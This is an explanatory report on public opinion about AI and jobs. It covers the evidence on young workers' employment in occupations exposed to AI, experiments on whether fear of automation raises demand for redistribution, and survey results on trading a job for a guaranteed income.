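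The 56% therefore measures how uneasy AI makes people, not how many Americans expect a family member to lose a job to AI within a year. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because many of these people would worry about their jobs even without it. In December 2025, only 34% of respondents to another Blue Rose poll ticked a box saying they had a secure job, although that figure includes people who don't work. Questions like these are more useful for comparing groups, or following the same group over time, than for estimating how many people expect to be out of work. Measuring how many people have lost jobs to AI depends on employment records and company decisions.

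### Where people are more hopeful

Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries, published in September 2026. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in 34 of them, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more jobs. The median shares were 46% for fewer jobs and 9% for more, with 25% unsure.

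Pew also asked about inequality. People in every country were more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to the Russian agency АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), which gives figures for several countries. The table shows the five countries where the largest shares expected a wider gap.

| Country | AI will lead to fewer jobs | AI will widen the gap between rich and poor |
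|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% |
| United States | 71% | 46% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% |

In most countries, no more than 10% of people thought AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor. Pakistan had the largest share, at 24%. In every country in the table, more people expected job losses than a wider gap, so a good many people must expect AI to cut jobs but either think it won't widen the gap or have no view on that.

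Nigeria was the only country where more people expected additional jobs than job losses (27% to 26%), and almost half of Nigerians gave neither answer. According to TechSpot, people with less money and education in many middle-income countries expected job losses less often, largely because more of them were unsure. Some of the apparent optimism in poorer countries therefore comes from people who have no opinion. People who have heard a lot about AI are also more likely to expect losses, so opinion in these countries could become more negative as AI becomes familiar.

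GZERO Media (2026) describes another international survey, in which Nigeria had the most positive balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance. GZERO Media links the optimism to expectations that AI will bring growth and wider opportunities. Brazil's position is surprising, because in the Pew survey 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States. People can apparently expect AI to improve their society and still worry about having it in their daily lives.

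Respondents from sub-Saharan Africa were also the most hopeful in the Collective Intelligence Project survey, where 80% thought the benefits of AI were likely to reach their region. They said business tools, health care and education would help, and named poor support for local languages as an obstacle. The project suggests that they may be drawing on experience of technologies that arrived without the older infrastructure, as mobile phones did in places with few landlines. These respondents had reliable internet access, so their answers probably reflect the views of connected city-dwellers better than those of farmers.

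Such hopes conflict with Trammell and Patel's forecast that poor countries would lose the advantage of their underused workers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 51% of Americans also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow the gap and 25% were unsure. Expecting a wider gap was more common among Democrats than Republicans (60% against 45%) and among graduates than people without a degree (62% against 46%). Graduates are also the workers most hopeful about their own jobs, so the belief that AI will increase inequality isn't confined to people who expect to lose from it.

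In several other countries, adults under 35 are the group most likely to expect job losses, though older people are still more often concerned about AI in daily life. The recent growth in that concern comes from young people, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

### How much to trust the figures

Pew recruits its survey panel by posting a letter and a small reward to households picked at random from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers between 90% and 98% of the population, and inviting the adult with the next birthday to join (Park 2026, *Methodology*). Members answer surveys regularly, mostly online, with some interviews by telephone. For the October 2026 survey, 88% of the panel members Pew approached took part, and the margin of error was plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

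Even so, only about 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit end up in a given survey, after refusals and dropouts. Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measures, so if people who throw away letters from research organisations also distrust technology companies, for example, the survey will understate distrust.

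People sign up for opt-in panels to answer questions, often for money. Blue Rose uses online panels of this general kind, and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular person would be in such a sample, so the usual margin of error doesn't strictly apply, however large the sample is. The volunteers also spend a lot of time online. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, 67% were under 35 and 98% encountered AI at least once a week, whereas 49% of American adults in the Pew survey that Good Faith Media describes had ever used an AI chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project says its survey is not a representative opinion poll.

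The answers a poll offers can matter more than its sample. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, leaving 1% for any other answer. In the Annenberg survey, which let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, 32% chose that answer and only 17% expected a positive effect. A campaigner could truthfully cite either 42% or 17% as the share of Americans with a favourable view. Blue Rose got very different answers to two similar questions. Asked about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, but asked about its long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

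Polls paid for by campaign groups need extra care, even when a reputable company does the fieldwork, because the sponsor can choose the questions and which results to publicise. The Groundwork survey asked workers whether AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, or improve it by taking over repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. Two-thirds expected it to make work worse, but neither answer fits someone who expects fewer jobs but easier work. Groundwork also has a view on policy, since one of its officials told Semafor that a public stake in AI companies could be part of a solution. Blue Rose's slides include a sample political advert claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so the firm has a professional interest in finding out which fears move voters.

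Pollsters without such an interest provide a check. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which eight in ten American adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. That is close to the 79% in the Blue Rose poll who were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, although the questions differ. Pew found that 46% of Americans expect a wider gap between rich and poor. This supports the direction of Groundwork's result on who will gain, but gives less support to the size of its 51% to 6% split, which comes from a single question to workers about AI in the workplace.

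## Has AI already cost people their jobs?

AI has probably cost some people their jobs, but too few to show up in national statistics. The clearest signs of harm are among workers in their early twenties. American firms now hire fewer of them for the kinds of work AI does well, but economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

### The job market at the end of 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000 (Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). Unemployment could fall despite the job losses because the rate counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, and that group shrank by 178,000 in November (Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026)). Employers have added an average of 71,000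 jobs a month this year, which is weak, but with almost no net immigration the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

Recent graduates are doing worse than the average worker. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the latest update from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and 42.5% of those with jobs did work that doesn't usually require a degree, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. In March 2026 the rate was 5.6%, against 4.2% for all workers and 3.1% for all graduates (University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?*). AI can't explain how this began, because graduate unemployment rose above the average worker's in early 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026), which gives that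 date, also finds that the gap has since become the widest on record.

### What "exposed to AI" means

To look for AI's effects, researchers need to know which jobs it could affect. Most start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Many studies use ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. On their usual scale, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this and 0.5 if it would need additional software. If an office clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which four need only a chatbot and two need additional software, the clerk's exposure is the average score, 0.5.

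Another method uses records of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's Claude models to the same list of tasks, and separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Since August 2026, researchers have also been able to use an official alternative, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

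Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI don't necessarily lose them. The clerk's employer may never buy the software, or the clerk may use the time saved to answer more letters. Cheaper service may also bring in enough customers to keep everyone busy, as in the insurance office described earlier. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* lists the limits of exposure measures among the reasons students aren't avoiding exposed degrees. A single exposure score could not have predicted Smith's (2026) finding, in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of men without a bachelor's degree.

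### No sudden break in the workforce as a whole

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution track whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. If clerks fell from 10% to 8% of the workforce while nurses rose from 5% to 7%, for example, the mix would have shifted by two points. They compare the shift since ChatGPT's release with those that followed personal computers and the internet, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*.

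In the Yale team's first release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising (NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*). By June 2026 the team still saw no connection between AI use and employment, although the change was somewhat sharper than in the early months of previous technologies, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. This is good evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence about small groups, whose losses may not show up in a national total.

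Researchers can look more closely in Denmark, where they can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 exposed occupations, surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing changes in pay and hours for people and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for others over the same period. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on either pay or hours. The result also held for early-career jobs and for the heaviest users.

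Humlum and Vestergaard reported in an earlier version of the paper that Danish workers did use the chatbots but saved only about 3% of their time on average. Employers reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as checking AI output. The comparison could miss a change that affected every employer in an occupation, including those without chatbots. It also ends before the much more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

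### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% overall, so they see no widespread displacement.

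Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

Most of the young people who missed out on exposed jobs seem to be working elsewhere. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. The first number then fell 11% to about 51 and the second rose 10% to about 47, for a total of 98.

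Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. If AI is the cause, it has mostly kept people from being hired, which is harder to notice than a layoff. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and do not appear where they mainly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge taught in schools and manuals, which is most of what beginners have, and complements the judgement people gain from practice.

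Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau data that match workers to employers, and measured exposure by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured each college subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take. They report that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed new graduates, partly because more of these graduates went into lower-paying sectors.

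Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who want a job but have stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the exposed jobs in ADP's data, but is not unemployed.

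The size of the ADP gap is a bigger problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data and about 2 points in the survey. The survey gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms. So the 19% figure describes the firms in the sample better than it describes the country.

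### Other reasons to hire fewer beginners

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms that stop expanding can cut hiring without laying anybody off. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, could also shrink by not replacing those who left. Both changes hurt people looking for a first job most. Remote work may also make beginners harder to train, and pandemic school closures may have left some graduates less prepared. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die* also cites uncertainty about tariffs, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still links weak hiring to interest rates and inflation.

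To separate these causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations that are similar in some other respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates, using firms in their data since 2018. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap, in percentage points |
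|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the pattern, perhaps partly because the measure is based on how occupations responded before 2020, when rate rises mainly hit industries that make goods. Tucker used another method and concluded that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the pattern remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

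Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after adjusting for all three factors, the estimate is no longer clearly different from zero. It isn't obvious that researchers should adjust for education. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as lost schooling, the smaller estimate is better. If AI hurts graduates because it does what they learned at college, adjusting for education hides some of AI's effect.

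The timing also suggests that AI may have played a part. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then fell back to its earlier level relative to other jobs by late 2022. If this were only a return to normal, the relative decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. It was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. However, some exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

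The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. That argument is weakened by the fact that AI affects them too. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks often have no degree and are highly exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among occupations with few graduates. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs, on top of a slowdown that would have hurt young people anyway, but nobody has convincingly measured how much of the decline AI caused.

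### Pay may move before employment

Employers can also benefit from AI by raising pay more slowly. The evidence for this is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) presents a paper that finds wage growth has slowed more in exposed occupations since 2022. The paper estimates that this accounts for about 28% of the fall in the extra pay that graduates earn, but does not claim that AI caused it.

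*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, also finds slower real wage growth in exposed occupations and no effect on employment. It finds that the lowest earners lose the most and top earners see no significant change. These losses at the bottom would widen inequality among workers, whereas the smaller pay advantage for graduates found in the previous study would narrow it.

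### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, up 160% from the same period of 2025 (中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026)). Meanwhile, announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026)).

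The November figure was more than sixteen times October's, and one company's plan, rather than a sudden improvement in AI, probably explains much of the increase. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 of November's cuts, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble, which has its headquarters in Ohio, said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Many of the jobs it plans to cut still exist, and the company may never cut some of them.

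A company's explanation for job cuts is also weak evidence of the cause. Executives sound more efficient to investors when they say AI let them cut staff than when they admit to poor sales or overhiring. Others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. A company might cut staff to pay for AI equipment that doesn't yet do the work of the people laid off. Even an honest executive may not know how many people the firm would have employed without AI. The count also leaves out vacancies that firms never advertise, which the payroll data suggest account for most of the effect.

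The totals are small too. American employers laid off roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025, while the cuts they blamed on AI in 2026 average about 13,000 a month. The reasons employers give are still worth tracking, since insurers and consumer goods makers now cite AI, as technology companies do (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)).

### The longer run

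Most of the studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so they cannot measure an effect that both groups share. If AI made the whole country richer and every employer hired more people, the gap between the groups might not change. If young people who could not find office work competed for jobs in shops and restaurants and pushed down pay there, the less exposed group would also be worse off, and the gap would understate the harm. The exposure ratings are also getting old, because Eloundou and colleagues based them on what language models could do in 2023. As AI agents and robots improve, some jobs in the less exposed group may become more exposed.

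Limited job losses so far do not rule out larger ones later. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology can change the content of work well before it affects earnings or hours. We can't tell from three and a half years of American data whether firms that have stopped hiring juniors will resume once they have reorganised, or are learning to do without them. If they don't resume, they will train fewer people for the experienced roles that now seem safe. In ten years experienced workers could be scarce and expensive, or AI could have learned to do their work too.

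It would be more worrying if the losses spread to experienced workers than if the gap among the young widened further, particularly if firms began dismissing people in exposed jobs more often. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they will update the main results of *No Widespread Displacement* every month, so such a change should be visible fairly soon after it starts, at least among ADP's clients.

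## Does fear of automation make people want more redistribution?

In many surveys, people who fear losing their jobs to machines also want more redistribution. Experiments that change how much people fear automation usually have a much smaller effect on these views, and some have none.

### Why fear should matter

The usual prediction is that people who fear losing their jobs will want more redistribution, because the welfare state acts as a kind of insurance. Suppose a tax of $1,000 a year pays for a benefit of $20,000 to anyone who loses their job that year. A worker with a 5% chance of losing her job gets back $1,000 on average, the same as she pays. If her risk rises to 25%, she gets back $5,000 on average for the same tax, so she should want a bigger benefit even if it means a higher tax. The benefit also redistributes money from people who keep their jobs to people who lose them.

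The prediction fails if the worker doesn't notice the risk, thinks it applies only to other people, or would rather keep the machine out than receive a payment after it arrives.

### What surveys and elections show

Using European survey data, the political scientists Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that people whose jobs involve more routine tasks, which are easier to automate, tend to favour more redistribution. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) cite this work as support for the prediction that people want redistribution as insurance against job loss, but add that other studies find no such link.

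The link looks strong when researchers measure fear directly. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work in March and April 2022. They asked how likely respondents were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. Workers who saw no risk favoured an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain they would lose their job favoured a rate of about a third.

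Measures of how easily a machine could do someone's job are a poorer guide to their views on redistribution. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences* summarises a study by Aina Gallego and colleagues in which this objective risk did not correlate with demand for redistribution or for policies to slow technological change. Other researchers have found that people's sense of their own risk barely matches the objective measures. For example, a cashier whose job could easily be automated may not worry about losing it.

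Automation risk is also linked to voting, though not only for parties that promise redistribution. According to Magistro and colleagues, people at greater risk have been more likely to vote for the left and also for the populist right. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites research by the political scientist Jane Gingrich as evidence that generous welfare did little to stop the drift to populist parties. Thomas Kurer, another political scientist, explains the drift by loss of status. A clerk who moves to a less respected job may feel that she has lost standing even if benefits make up the difference in pay.

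Gallego, Kurer and Schöll found that in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2017, automation raised turnout and support for the governing party among workers who benefited from it, mostly those with middle or high levels of education.

All of this evidence is observational, because nobody chose at random whose job would be at risk. Workers who find it hard to learn new skills, for example, may both fear machines and want a generous welfare state, even if the fear has no effect on their politics. Some of the voting studies compare regions or follow changes over time, which rules out some explanations of this kind but not all.

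### Telling workers about their risk

Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees which text. Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that telling participants about automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. Participants kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019). Golin and Rauh note that Zhang's texts changed what people believed about automation, but they consider her policy results inconclusive.

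In their own experiment, Golin and Rauh asked workers to guess their risk, then showed half of them the average guess of people in the same occupation from a May 2020 survey. For example, a driver who had guessed 20% might read that other drivers put the risk at 45%. The text attributed the figure to expert economists at Oxford for some workers and to people in similar jobs for others, but the stated source made no reliable difference.

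Golin and Rauh found that showing workers a figure for automation risk above their own guess increased their support for redistribution, while a figure below it had little effect. They combined answers about taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations among workers who saw a figure less than 50 points above their guess, and by 0.34 among those who saw one at least 50 points above it. A rise of 0.34 would move the median person above about 63% of people.

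Workers who received the worst news also wanted an average income tax rate four percentage points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. The basic income estimate is less certain because the calculation gives heavy weight to people who move from wanting no payment to wanting a small one. These workers put their chance of joining or staying in a union nine points higher, but were no more willing to retrain or change occupation.

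The causal effect was still much smaller than the correlation. Among otherwise similar workers, those certain of losing their job scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the index than those who saw no risk. Seeing a figure 100 points above their own guess raised workers' scores by only 0.22. (The paper's text gives 0.34 for this estimate, but its regression results show 0.22.) So part of the correlation probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers. But workers may also have doubted the figure because it came from other workers' guesses. If so, their fear rose by less than the figure implied, and the experiment understates the effect of real fear.

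### Experiments that name AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what politicians could achieve by talking about AI. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, while a control group read no statement.

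In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. It hardly changed support for redistribution, which here covered minimum wages, a universal income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. The slight rise in support was about the same among people who had read the optimistic statement, so fear is unlikely to be the reason.

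About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and no longer found any differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's governing coalition had collapsed, and either event may have outweighed the influence of a short text about robots.

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task those workers perform most often. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

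Using AI can also change people's politics without frightening them. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and became more positive about the technology, yet they showed more support for progressive social policy.

### Why the results differ

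Golin and Rauh gave workers a figure for their own occupation, whereas Battiston and colleagues' statements described the whole economy and did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Since many people already expect AI to destroy jobs but not theirs, they may learn little from a text about the country and have no reason to want more insurance. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, an experiment in Japan due to finish in March 2027, will test a country-wide belief more directly. Members of a panel of about 10,000 people will estimate how many of every 100 workers have jobs highly exposed to AI.

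But a personal threat can also make people want to prevent the loss rather than insure against it. A worker who has just watched a program do her main task may prefer a tax that makes the program more expensive. If the tax works, she keeps her job and full pay, whereas a benefit would replace only part of her pay after she lost the job.

An average can also hide large changes that cancel each other out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced their concern, but it moved demand for policy in opposite directions depending on what people had believed beforehand.

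People also care about who is to blame for a job loss. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who found that offshoring did more than automation and AI to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers. The insurance argument doesn't explain this difference, because a family needs the same help with the rent whether it lost a job to a machine, a migrant or a foreign factory.

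Many people don't seem to think that employers who automate have done anything wrong. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit showed Americans a story about automation. They thought firms were justified in automating, and their support for government intervention did not rise. Magistro and colleagues asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge a firm that introduced new technology. People thought the decision was fairer when they also read about benefits, particularly a price cut of 20% to 50%, but their policy preferences did not change. Everyone in that experiment read about automation, so it can't show whether reading about automation affects views on policy.

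Politicians can influence whom people blame. When Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, described automation in politicised language, readers became more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which increased their support for redistribution. In practice, politicians have more often blamed trade and immigration than automation for lost jobs, and Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms in Europe or the United States. If a party began to present AI as something owners do to workers, the small effects in most of these experiments might not predict how the public would respond.

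Party loyalty can also determine how people respond to a threat. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022) describes American experiments in which Republicans who learned how exposed their own jobs were to technology became slightly more supportive of Republican candidates. This happened whether their exposure was high or low, so the result is hard to explain as a demand for insurance.

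Views on regulating AI don't yet follow party lines in the same way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that neither left-right ideology nor occupation predicted support for regulation. Workers who disagree about taxes and benefits may therefore agree about restricting AI.

### Expecting harm and thinking politics is rigged

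Fear of automation might change people's trust in politics even where it doesn't change their views on taxes. In June and July 2026, Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey. Jacobs grouped workers by whether they most value pay, purpose, community or status in their work.

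In the British part of the survey, workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the political and economic system is "rigged to serve the rich and powerful". Fear for their own job was not linked to this view. The table shows how many standard deviations more strongly workers held each view for each standard deviation of extra pessimism about their industry.

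| What workers value most | The system is rigged (UK) | AI will harm politics (four countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Purpose | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Community | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Status | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The link with thinking the system is rigged looks strongest among workers who value status, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The four-country differences are more reliable, and there the link is weakest among workers who mainly value pay. These numbers are partly inflated because Jacobs asked about AI's effects on politics and on people's industries in the same set of questions, so anyone who tends to tick "negative" throughout strengthens the link. He asked separately whether the system is rigged, which makes that result more convincing.

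Jacobs also found some support for the insurance prediction. British workers who expected harm to their industry leaned towards redistribution, and the link was clear among those who value pay or purpose most. White-collar workers who feared for their own jobs also leaned towards redistribution. Among manual and service workers, that fear had no reliable link to support for redistribution.

He suggests that people who value work for more than the pay react more strongly because cash can't replace what they would lose, which might explain why welfare didn't stop the populist vote. His voting data don't fit this well. Workers who value purpose or status were less likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party if they expected AI to harm their industry, and the other two groups showed no reliable link between this expectation and how they intended to vote.

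Jacobs stresses that all his political results are correlations from a single survey. Someone who already believes that the rich run everything may expect AI to harm workers for that reason. Following the same workers before and after AI reached their industry would help show which belief came first.

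## Do people want a guaranteed income or guaranteed work?

When pollsters make people choose, more pick guaranteed work than a guaranteed income. But most employed people say they would leave their current job for a guaranteed income, often one smaller than their pay. These answers are compatible, because people can want to work without wanting to keep their current job.

### Why replacing the wage may not be enough

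Economists have usually treated work as something people put up with for money. On that view, a worker who loses a $50,000 job and receives $50,000 a year instead is better off, because she also has more free time. Sociologists object that a job can also give people colleagues, a routine, a sense of purpose and a place in society, which the money alone does not provide.

Jacobs, whose four-country survey of workers appeared in the previous section, puts the two views into one formula. The yearly payment that would leave a worker exactly as well off without the job is

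T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is her pay, N_W is what the job gives her besides pay, and N_NW is what she would have in its place. Dividing by α, the value she puts on an extra dollar, turns the difference into money.

Suppose a librarian earns $50,000 a year. Her colleagues and her sense of being useful are worth $15,000 a year to her, and the free time and friendships she would have without the job are worth $9,000. She would need $56,000 a year to be as well off without the job. If a warehouse worker on the same pay values the job's other benefits at $2,000 and the free time he would have without it at $12,000, he would need only $40,000. A programme that replaced everyone's wage in full would leave the librarian worse off and the warehouse worker better off.

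### What it would take to make people leave

To find out how common each type is, Jacobs asked workers how important eight things were to their working lives, including pay, learning, socialising and recognition. He grouped them by what they rated highest. Of the 6,224 workers he could classify, a third put purpose first, a category that includes learning and contributing to society. Another 26% put pay and benefits first, 23% community and 17% status. Each group was about as common among low earners as among high earners.

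These shares depend on how he broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave two or three things the same top score, and he assigned each of them to whichever of those things fewer workers rate that highly. Workers who gave the highest rating to both pay and something else were never assigned to pay, so more than 26% of workers care about pay at least as much as anything else.

He then asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income. The offer started at 60% of their salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120%, and they would keep benefits such as their pension. By 80% a slight majority had accepted, and by 100% about three-quarters had. A fifth refused even 120%. The share who refused was 16% in the United Kingdom, 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs.

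| What workers value most | Share, four countries | Share, United States | Median income needed to quit, as % of salary | Would refuse 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 33% | 34% | 90% | 23% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 38% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | 23% | 18% | 80% | 17% |
| Status | 17% | 11% | 70% | 17% |

Most people are therefore less attached to their jobs than one might expect. Even in the group that values purpose most, half would leave for 90% of their salary or less. After adjusting for factors such as age and income, Jacobs estimates that purpose-driven workers ask for about two percentage points of salary more than pay-driven ones, or about six if he allows for those who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, that is between $1,100 and $3,500 a year. The average difference is modest because many workers ask for little or nothing extra, while a minority would not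 leave for any amount he offered.

Expected pay rises, which would make an income tied to current salary a bad deal, don't seem to explain the refusals. If they did, young workers should ask for the most, since they have the most raises ahead of them. But among those who accepted an offer, workers under 30 asked for the least, 73% of salary on average, compared with 78% among those aged 55 and over. Refusal was also about as common among low earners as among high earners. The survey doesn't show whether some people refused because they doubted that anyone would keep paying them for life.

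Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them also asked for less. They may have been comparing the offer with a job they might soon lose anyway, or pessimistic people may settle for less.

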